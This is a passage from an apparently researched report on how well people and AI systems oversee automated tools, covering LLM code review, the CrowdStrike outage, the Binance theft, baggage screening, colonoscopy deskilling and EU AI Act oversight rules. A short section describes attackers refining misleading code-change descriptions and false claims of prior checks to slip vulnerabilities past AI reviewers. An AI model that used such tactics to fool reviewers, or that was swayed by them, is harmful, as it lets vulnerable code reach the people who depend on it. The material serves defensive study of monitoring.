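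The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it directly whether each claim was true, it rejected 76% of the false assurances, nearly the same share as for false alarms. It could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless asked. This weakens the hope that two machines will make independent errors, because the second machine missed more flaws when the first had missed them.

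Rewording assurances as claims to verify at first raised the model's detection rate from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Neither printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance nor removing all assurances helped, and removing them made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true.

A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, without judging the function as a whole. It then judged the function using a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test the researchers had specified in advance, this raised detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not worsen results when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain of six points could be due to chance. The notes were artificial and the models saw each function in isolation, so the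 size of the benefit in a real company is uncertain. But the extra step only doubles the number of requests to the model, which probably costs little compared with an analyst's time.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software sent more than eight million Windows computers into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Falcon runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. It includes machine learning models, but the faulty file contained detection rules that people had written.

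CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of Falcon released that February. A new type of rule could compare 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every rule accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never had to read it. The automated tests didn't check the 21st value either.

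One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st place. A checking program called the Content Validator approved the new rules because it also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

This was a latent error in Reason's sense, and engineers could have found it beforehand by testing a rule with a specific value in each place, as CrowdStrike now does. The engineers also seem to have become complacent about their own automation. The company's preliminary review, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes, lists "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and earlier successful releases among the reasons for releasing the rules. Experiments on complacency usually study the people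 who operate a machine, but its designers can trust a check too much for the same reason.

The damage was so large because CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. If it had first sent them to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* shows that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But the argument that engineers can fix every copy at once holds only if the copies still work. A computer that keeps crashing often cannot download a correction, so a technician has to repair it by hand. As a result, it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations to come back online.

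CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers decide when to accept new rules. However, the company distributes these rules quickly so that Falcon can recognise new methods of attack, and the last customers to receive them are exposed to those attacks for longest.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the attackers' preparations began in June and included malicious downloads and sham job interviews. On 20 October the attackers used one engineer's compromised computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to reach two other engineers.

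ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance's automated protection failed to recognise the malicious software, which was new. In the months before the theft, the company's security team spotted 57 other threats that it believed came from North Korea. Monitoring evidently caught many threats, but attackers who keep trying need to succeed only once.

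Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the theft. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." The published facts fit his argument, but nothing in them suggests that the tool was meant to detect intruders, which limits what we can learn from the theft about AI monitoring.

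The theft does illustrate a risk of using agents to handle alerts, as is now done. A tool that acts for employees needs access to their systems, and anyone who takes control of it gets that access too. An agent that can lock accounts or disconnect computers would be a valuable target, so the person who sets its permissions can make a serious latent error even if the agent's judgments are excellent.

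Segal also notes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has infected a work laptop must admit to job hunting to report it. He had no evidence that this delayed anyone at Binance, but companies could promise in advance not to punish such reports, at almost no cost. Binance's response included rebuilding its AI tools, tightening access and expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

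### Rare weapons in baggage

Most baggage screeners will never see a bomb, except in the test images that airports use to keep them alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects visual search in the laboratory. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in artificial images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

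When targets are rare, people stop looking sooner and report fewer doubtful shapes, as in mammography. A long run of correct "nothing here" answers encourages them to give that answer faster. When tools were rare, Wolfe's volunteers tended to give up in less time than they needed to find one.

Some of these misses may be slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested that people press "no" out of habit just before they recognise the target. When participants could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used images more like real baggage, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

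Professional training does not remove the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that 125 new American screeners detected threats better when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did.

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested automated explosives detection with screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the software helped them only with bare explosive material, which lacks the wires and detonator that help screeners recognize a bomb. The software helped screeners with less than a year's experience find more of both.

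The researchers also tested the software with and without letting screeners examine and dismiss its alarms. Making the alarms final led to more detected explosives and slightly more false alarms. As in the London mammography study, people who could overrule the software rejected some of its correct findings along with its mistakes.

An explosives detector may not raise an alarm for a bag that contains a gun or a knife. Few published experiments show whether screeners then search the bag less carefully, but a laboratory study with abstract images gives some reason for concern. In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) describe an experiment in which software marked 75% of the targets. The marks improved performance overall, but volunteers looked at less of each image and missed more of the unmarked targets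 than they did without the software.

An explosives detector does not flag knives, so every knife is an unmarked target. The flagged share in the break-even formula is zero, and no gain from flagging offsets any loss if screeners miss more knives. The software could still help if it saved screeners time and they spent it looking for knives. An airport that tested only how many explosives its staff found would not learn whether they were finding more knives or fewer.

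### Opponents who look for blind spots

Smugglers and hackers can change their methods to avoid detection software, which a tumour does not do. Suppose a machine always detects 19 of 20 equally common kinds of weapon and never detects the twentieth, while a human screener detects 80% of every kind. If smugglers choose weapons at random, the machine catches 95% of them and the screener catches 80%. If they know about the twentieth kind and use only that, the machine catches none and the screener still catches 80%. Average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to security against an informed opponent.

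An attacker must first find the blind spot, and identical machines make this easier. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, examined a second-hand scanner of a model that American airports had used until 2013. They practised on it and found ways to hide weapons and explosives from it. A method that works on one scanner should work on others with the same settings. Human screeners also have blind spots, but these differ from person to person, and a smuggler cannot practise on a screener in private.

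Attackers can practise on language models even more easily. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who repeatedly refined misleading descriptions of code changes and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI reviewers. Cruder attempts could backfire by making the reviewers more likely to flag the code. Another study that Liu and Gao cite found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models, though it used only 100 samples. Because models tend to accept assurances, a skilled attacker would probably claim that the code had already passed a check.

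Developers can fix a blind spot in every copy of a system, but only after they learn of it, and attackers who exploit one successfully have no reason to report it. Attackers also abandon the methods that the system has learned to detect, so test results go out of date in a way that they do not in mammography.

Using people as well as software should force an attacker to exploit two different sets of blind spots, but only if the people judge independently. Microsoft's trial suggests that relying on the agent could weaken this protection. At the trial's rates, if an attacker could make every malicious email look harmless to the agent, analysts who saw its verdicts would catch 54% of them, compared with 83% for analysts without the agent. If the product hid the emails it cleared, analysts would catch none of them.

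## Surveys and before-and-after studies of skill loss

Most of the experiments described so far tested people over a few sessions. People who work with automation for months or years may also become worse at finding problems without it, as Bainbridge predicted. Researchers call this deskilling. If it happens, a machine failure will do more harm the longer people have used the machine. The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, and the evidence on air traffic controllers comes from a survey.

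### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The most important are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything suspicious.

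Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

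Before they started using the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, suspects that doctors unconsciously wait for the green box and pay less attention when it cannot appear, according to Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025). Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, replied that three months seems a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. His objection is a good one against the idea that doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas, but weaker against Romańczyk's explanation, because a habit of attention can change quickly, and perhaps change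 back. In Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*, Romańczyk said his team could not check whether detection recovered because the centres had begun to receive different patients.

### Other explanations for the fall

The change in patients is also the main reason to doubt the result. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that doctors who did twice as many examinations may have paid less attention to each. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, not the screening ones that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may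 have risen much less.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they lacked the data to adjust for some other factors. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and nobody had recorded how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that inspection time could strongly affect how much doctors found.

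With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully on all days, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The difference between 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it is small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the pattern looks like regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre that started highest, but by only about one and four points at the two that started near 22%. However, regression should also have raised the low rates, and detection fell at all four centres, so it can't explain the overall fall unless all the centres happened to start with an unusually good three months.

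It is also uncertain how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But they found only about 90 in total, so the true rate could have changed by nearly half in either direction.

If the fall was real, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the "unaided" doctors in many trials also use AI on other patients, so they may have become worse without it. Zhou replies that this argument is hard to support without checking how each trial was run. The German breast screening study may have the same problem, since some of its radiologists switched back and forth between the software and their usual viewer.

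### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

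| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed measurably between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible but not likely.

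Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone, which fits Romańczyk's account of doctors waiting for a box. This is only partly reassuring for hospitals, because a sudden software failure is more like the Polish situation than the Norwegian one.

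*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the software arrived continued to improve without it, and those who had found few stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its research team. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

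A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, uses the same Japanese data to propose a much more worrying effect, that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. Distraction might explain the difference in adenomas, but an invasive cancer is usually much easier to see than a small polyp, so the software is unlikely to have made doctors overlook half the cancers. More likely, patients with cancer were more often examined in the rooms without AI, despite the researchers' efforts to match the groups. If so, the groups also differed too much to settle the question of deskilling.

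*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, rates the Polish result as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect. That rating seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which the review does not cover, makes a lasting loss of skill seem less likely.

### What air traffic controllers report

Cindy Hendrikse surveyed air traffic controllers from South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for her doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town. She writes in allAfrica that they reported complacency, over-reliance on automation, fading manual skills and a heavier workload when the automation failed.

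Most of the controllers said their automated systems did not work together properly and that they used unofficial workarounds. Some still preferred to write flight details on paper because typing slowed them down at busy times. According to Hendrikse, the workarounds had led to incidents in which aircraft came too close together. In those cases, the controller's final error would have followed an earlier one by the designers and managers who supplied incompatible systems.

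A survey is good evidence for the workarounds, since controllers know what they do and official records may omit it. It is much weaker evidence that skills have faded, since people often misjudge their own abilities. Hendrikse's article doesn't give the number of respondents or say how she recruited them, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The respondents also said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it.

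To show that skills have declined, researchers would have to test controllers in a simulator with the automation switched off, then either repeat the test some years later or compare the results with those of controllers who work without automation. Surveys of other professions also record opinions about skill loss without testing for it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills.

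Hendrikse began her research because accidents and incidents had risen in South Africa while new technology was supposed to be making flying safer. In 2021–22, general aviation accidents rose by 69% on the previous year and incidents by 77%. These figures can't show that automation was the cause. General aviation is largely private flights, flying lessons and other non-airline flying, and many accidents in small aircraft have nothing to do with air traffic control. People also flew less in the previous year, during the pandemic, so accidents would probably have risen anyway as flying resumed.

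Controllers' own reports of incidents and hazards, which are more relevant evidence, increased in 2023–24. But reports also increase when staff become more willing to make them, which safety managers usually encourage. A better test would measure the change in incidents per flight after each control centre adopted a system and compare it with the change over the same period at centres that had not yet adopted it.

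### Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced doctor who relies on AI may lose a skill but can probably recover it with practice, and managers can compare the doctor's results with earlier ones. A trainee who starts with AI may never acquire the skill, and a before-and-after study cannot detect this because there are no earlier results. Researchers have to compare trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it, testing both groups without AI.

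The problem would also be slow to appear in a hospital's figures. Suppose a department replaces one of its 20 radiologists each year, and each newcomer's unaided sensitivity is 10 points lower than their predecessor's. The department's average would fall by only half a point a year, too little to notice among the ordinary variation.

Lenharo describes a randomised trial of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, with programmers instead of medical trainees. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. But the trial covered one short task, and the assisted engineers might have caught up with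 more practice.

Medical studies have had mixed results. In Norway, the less experienced doctors, who had each done at least 100 colonoscopies, found more polyps while the AI was on but kept no clear benefit afterwards. They were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced that result.

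Many studies of trainees measure only how well they do with AI's help. For example, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten Romanian radiology residents to reassess mammograms with AI. The residents identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0% without AI. The researchers did not then retest the residents without AI to see what they had learned.

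### When a skill can safely lapse

People have abandoned many skills without much harm. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for polyps might spend the effort on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

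Outages would have to be very common to cancel the benefit of good software. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. If AI does this when it is on, and doctors used to it do 6 points worse than before when it is off, it would still increase detection overall unless it were off more than 57% of the time (8 ÷ 14). If the trials compared AI with doctors who had already become 6 points worse, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the true gain is only 2 points. AI would then break even at 25% downtime (2 ÷ 8), still far more than most hospitals would accept.

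Such averages can hide a dangerous outage, so people also need a workable fallback, which need not be the old skill. A hospital whose software stops can postpone a routine colonoscopy, but air traffic controllers must still handle the aircraft already in the air. Typing flight plans by hand was far too slow as a fallback for British air traffic control, whereas double reading in Aberdeen protected the women whose mammograms never reached the AI.

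The hardest condition to meet is that people notice when the automation fails. A surgeon can often see that an operation has gone wrong, but when software misses a polyp, it shows no box, just as it would if there were no polyp. The doctor can detect the miss only by finding the polyp unaided. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist quoted by Rosenbluth, says AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change as the world around it changes.

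A hospital could partly replace the doctor's vigilance with regular audits of what the software misses. But auditors must be able to recognise those misses, so at least some people must keep the skill. An audit also comes too late for the patient whose polyp the software has just missed, which can happen even if the software never has an outage. The case for letting a skill lapse is therefore much weaker for spotting what the software overlooks than for open abdominal surgery.

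## Tests of remedies and the rules on human oversight

A person has to notice what the software misses, and researchers have tested several ways to make that more likely. Some change what the software displays, and others change the working routine or regularly check the staff and the system. The European Union is also making human oversight a legal duty, so it matters whether overseers can do what the law requires.

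### Explanations

Many designers hope that people will follow wrong advice from software less often if it comes with an explanation. In medical imaging, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the software's answer. If the colours fall on healthy tissue, the person reading the image has a reason to doubt the answer.

Pesapane's group in Milan got the most encouraging result. The researchers secretly altered ratings shown to six radiologists. An altered rating misled the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before forming their own view, and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) when it came with a heatmap, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

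The true benefit is probably smaller. The radiologists read the mammograms first without AI, then with ratings alone and then with heatmaps, so by the last session they had already worked with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time and may have trusted it less. The researchers' statistical model also gives a weaker effect, an odds ratio of 0.56, which would reduce 36% to about 24%. The altered ratings may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the researchers changed only the rating and kept the real system's heatmap, the heatmap would sometimes not have matched the rating. The mismatch would be less common when the system itself made the mistake.

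Pesapane's remark that AI can "make an error more persuasive", which gave the article its headline, was about confident algorithms, not heatmaps. But in a separate column, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software looked, not why, and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

A larger, older experiment gives that warning some support. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each with advice from a simulated AI. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* gives their accuracy with two kinds of explanation:

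| Explanation | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A box around the suspicious area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar images from earlier patients | 85.3% | 26.1% |

With boxes, physicians also tended to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. Even so, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so they would improve average accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. They didn't help physicians notice wrong advice. This comparison is between two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether either is better than none.

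Most research on AI explanations does not test whether they protect people from errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used special designs, one meant to slow people down and the other to present contrasting arguments.

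Ordinary heatmaps may make little difference. In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons correctly diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans on their own, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps could be due to chance.

Explanations are also poorly suited to the error that led the Nottingham readers to miss so many cancers. When software misses a tumour, it usually marks nothing, so the reader has no explanation to question.

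### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People can also record their own answer before they see the AI's. They then search the whole image unaided, and the absence of an AI flag can't lead them to stop early. Pesapane calls this the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

His own experiment gives it little support. When the Milan radiologists saw the altered rating only after a first reading, they moved towards it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), compared with 36.1% when they saw it first. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a reader can abandon a correct answer only after giving one, but a large benefit should still have been visible.

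An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 trials in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer fell by 42%. At that rate, a person who switches half the time at one level of confidence switches 37% of the time at the next level up. This held after the researchers allowed for whether the AI and the person were right. Deciding first may therefore protect people mainly when they are sure of their answer, and people are seldom sure about a faint spot on a mammogram.

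The German safety net goes further, because its alert can lead a reader to add a recall but not to withdraw one. This results in some extra recalls. Any routine in which people decide before seeing the AI's result also loses much of the time that AI could save, since they still have to read every case in full.

### Planted test cases

A manager who adopts these remedies still won't know whether staff catch the AI's errors. The manager can check by planting cases with known answers in the ordinary workload, as airports do with images of weapons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a proposal to monitor dependence on AI with "reliance drills". Microsoft's email trial used falsified verdicts in much the same way, and Evans and colleagues showed that researchers can plant cases in a working clinic too.

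Suppose a screening service has ten readers and shows each of them 20 mammograms a year on which the AI has missed a visible cancer. If together they find 140 of the 200 cancers, their true detection rate is probably between 64% and 76%. For a single reader who finds 14 of 20, the range is about 50% to 85%. The test is therefore precise enough to judge the service but not an individual reader.

Planting 20 mammograms that show cancer would barely increase the workload of a British reader who examines 5,000 a year. But it would raise the number of cancers the reader sees by almost half, because those 5,000 would include only about 45 real ones. This may make readers a little more alert, which is good for patients but means the test results would overstate how well readers perform without planted cases. The evidence for this benefit is indirect. Volunteers in Wolfe's baggage experiments missed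 fewer tools when tools were more common, and feedback helped Mackworth's radar observers.

Planting cases has other drawbacks. Staff have to remove each planted case before anybody sends a recall letter, and readers who keep learning that the AI missed a planted cancer may come to trust it less than its accuracy warrants.

### Showing uncertainty

Software can display a confidence score with its answers, so that people know which ones to check. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a confidence score helped people to trust a model more appropriately. In the radiography study by Rainey and colleagues, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so the percentage may not have caused the rise.

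A general warning seems to help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Such a warning applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help clinicians choose which ones to check.

A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and it may not be on unfamiliar images. A score that is accurate on average can also be misleading for some patients, such as the women at Johns Hopkins who had earlier surgery or biopsy clips.

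*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that the software give no answer when an image is unsuitable, and describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues that shows why. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A hospital that adopts this remedy needs enough staff to read the difficult images that the software rejects.

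### Letting the AI act alone on clear cases

If people add little on the easiest cases, an organisation can leave those to the AI and have staff spend their time on the rest. The AI's output then can't mislead staff about the easiest cases, because they don't read them.

In the German screening study, a single reading of every examination that the software tagged as normal took about 690 hours, based on the median reading speeds that Eisemann and colleagues report. Radiologists found 20 cancers among those examinations, or one for every 34 hours of reading. Among the other examinations, they found roughly one cancer for every half hour of reading.

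The drawback is that no reader can catch what the AI misses, and spot checks would hardly help. At the German detection rate, a hospital that reread 1,000 tagged examinations would usually find no cancer, even if the software began missing three times as many cancers as before. To detect that change, the hospital would have to wait for interval cancers to appear or test the software with known cancers.

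Yet checking everything is not a reliable alternative. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline answers. The study recorded what people thought of each approach, but not which one caught more errors.

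### Monitoring and backups

A person who reads one image at a time cannot tell that a threshold is wrong for a whole hospital. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which staff study results over days or weeks and then adjust or retrain the system. The London researchers who reset the NHS pilot's threshold were doing systemic oversight. The paper adds a third layer, compliance oversight, for enforcing laws and contracts.

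Before installing an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms. This reveals changes in the software but not in the X-ray machines, because the stored images stay the same. To detect a change in new images, staff have to track how often the software flags images from each machine. Somebody needs the time to do this and the authority to change the settings.

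Monitoring takes time to reveal a fault, so an organisation may also want a backup. The backup is useless if it has the same fault, as British air traffic control found when its identical second system stopped too. Buying AI from a second vendor may not solve the problem if both vendors trained their systems on the same mislabelled public images.

A second system also produces its own false alarms. In the earlier example, an AI wrongly flagged about 60 of 992 healthy women. If staff act on a flag from either of two such systems, and the systems' false alarms are unrelated, the number of healthy women wrongly flagged rises to about 115. Using the second system only when the first is out of action avoids the extra false alarms, but then it cannot catch what the first one misses.

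### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, detect unexpected behaviour and "remain aware" of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists further abilities that the Act expects of overseers, such as interpreting the system's output and overriding, reversing or disregarding it.

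These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" and do not generally require a person to check every output, so systemic oversight might satisfy them for some uses.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention a specific psychological bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, but can hardly confirm that a radiologist kept it in mind at the end of a long list of scans. If clinicians still follow wrong advice after hearing that a system is unreliable, awareness probably does very little to protect patients.

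The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws

Medical devices have the later date. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The European Parliament had proposed regulating them mainly through medical device law, but the final amendment did not adopt that proposal. A pending revision of medical device law could still limit how much of the AI Act applies to them.

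Many older systems will be exempt from the duties even after August 2028. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage vendors from major redesigns, even those that would correct a fault.

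Civil aviation is one of the sectors that the Act mostly does not regulate directly. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules. The amendment extends this to more parts of aviation law. An air traffic control centre therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 itself on either date, and its duties will depend on the aviation rules.

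The amendment also weakened a duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules that mandate human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. People mostly cannot do the checking the rules require, he wrote, but the rules reassure the public and so legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. Officials and vendors can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

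Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

Studies of monitoring contradict the strongest form of Green's premise, because they show that people can catch some AI errors, though far from all of them. Most of the radiologists who disagreed with the fracture software were right, and Microsoft's analysts noticed just over half of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared.

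Green's proposal does not depend on the strongest form, however, because it asks only for evidence. A better objection is that evidence from before adoption may not hold afterwards, as the NHS pilot showed. Waiting for evidence can also do harm when the AI is good, because radiologists go on missing cancers that it could catch. These objections favour a shorter test before adoption and continued measurement afterwards, which would keep most of what he proposed.

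Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Elish argues that the person nearest the failure protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

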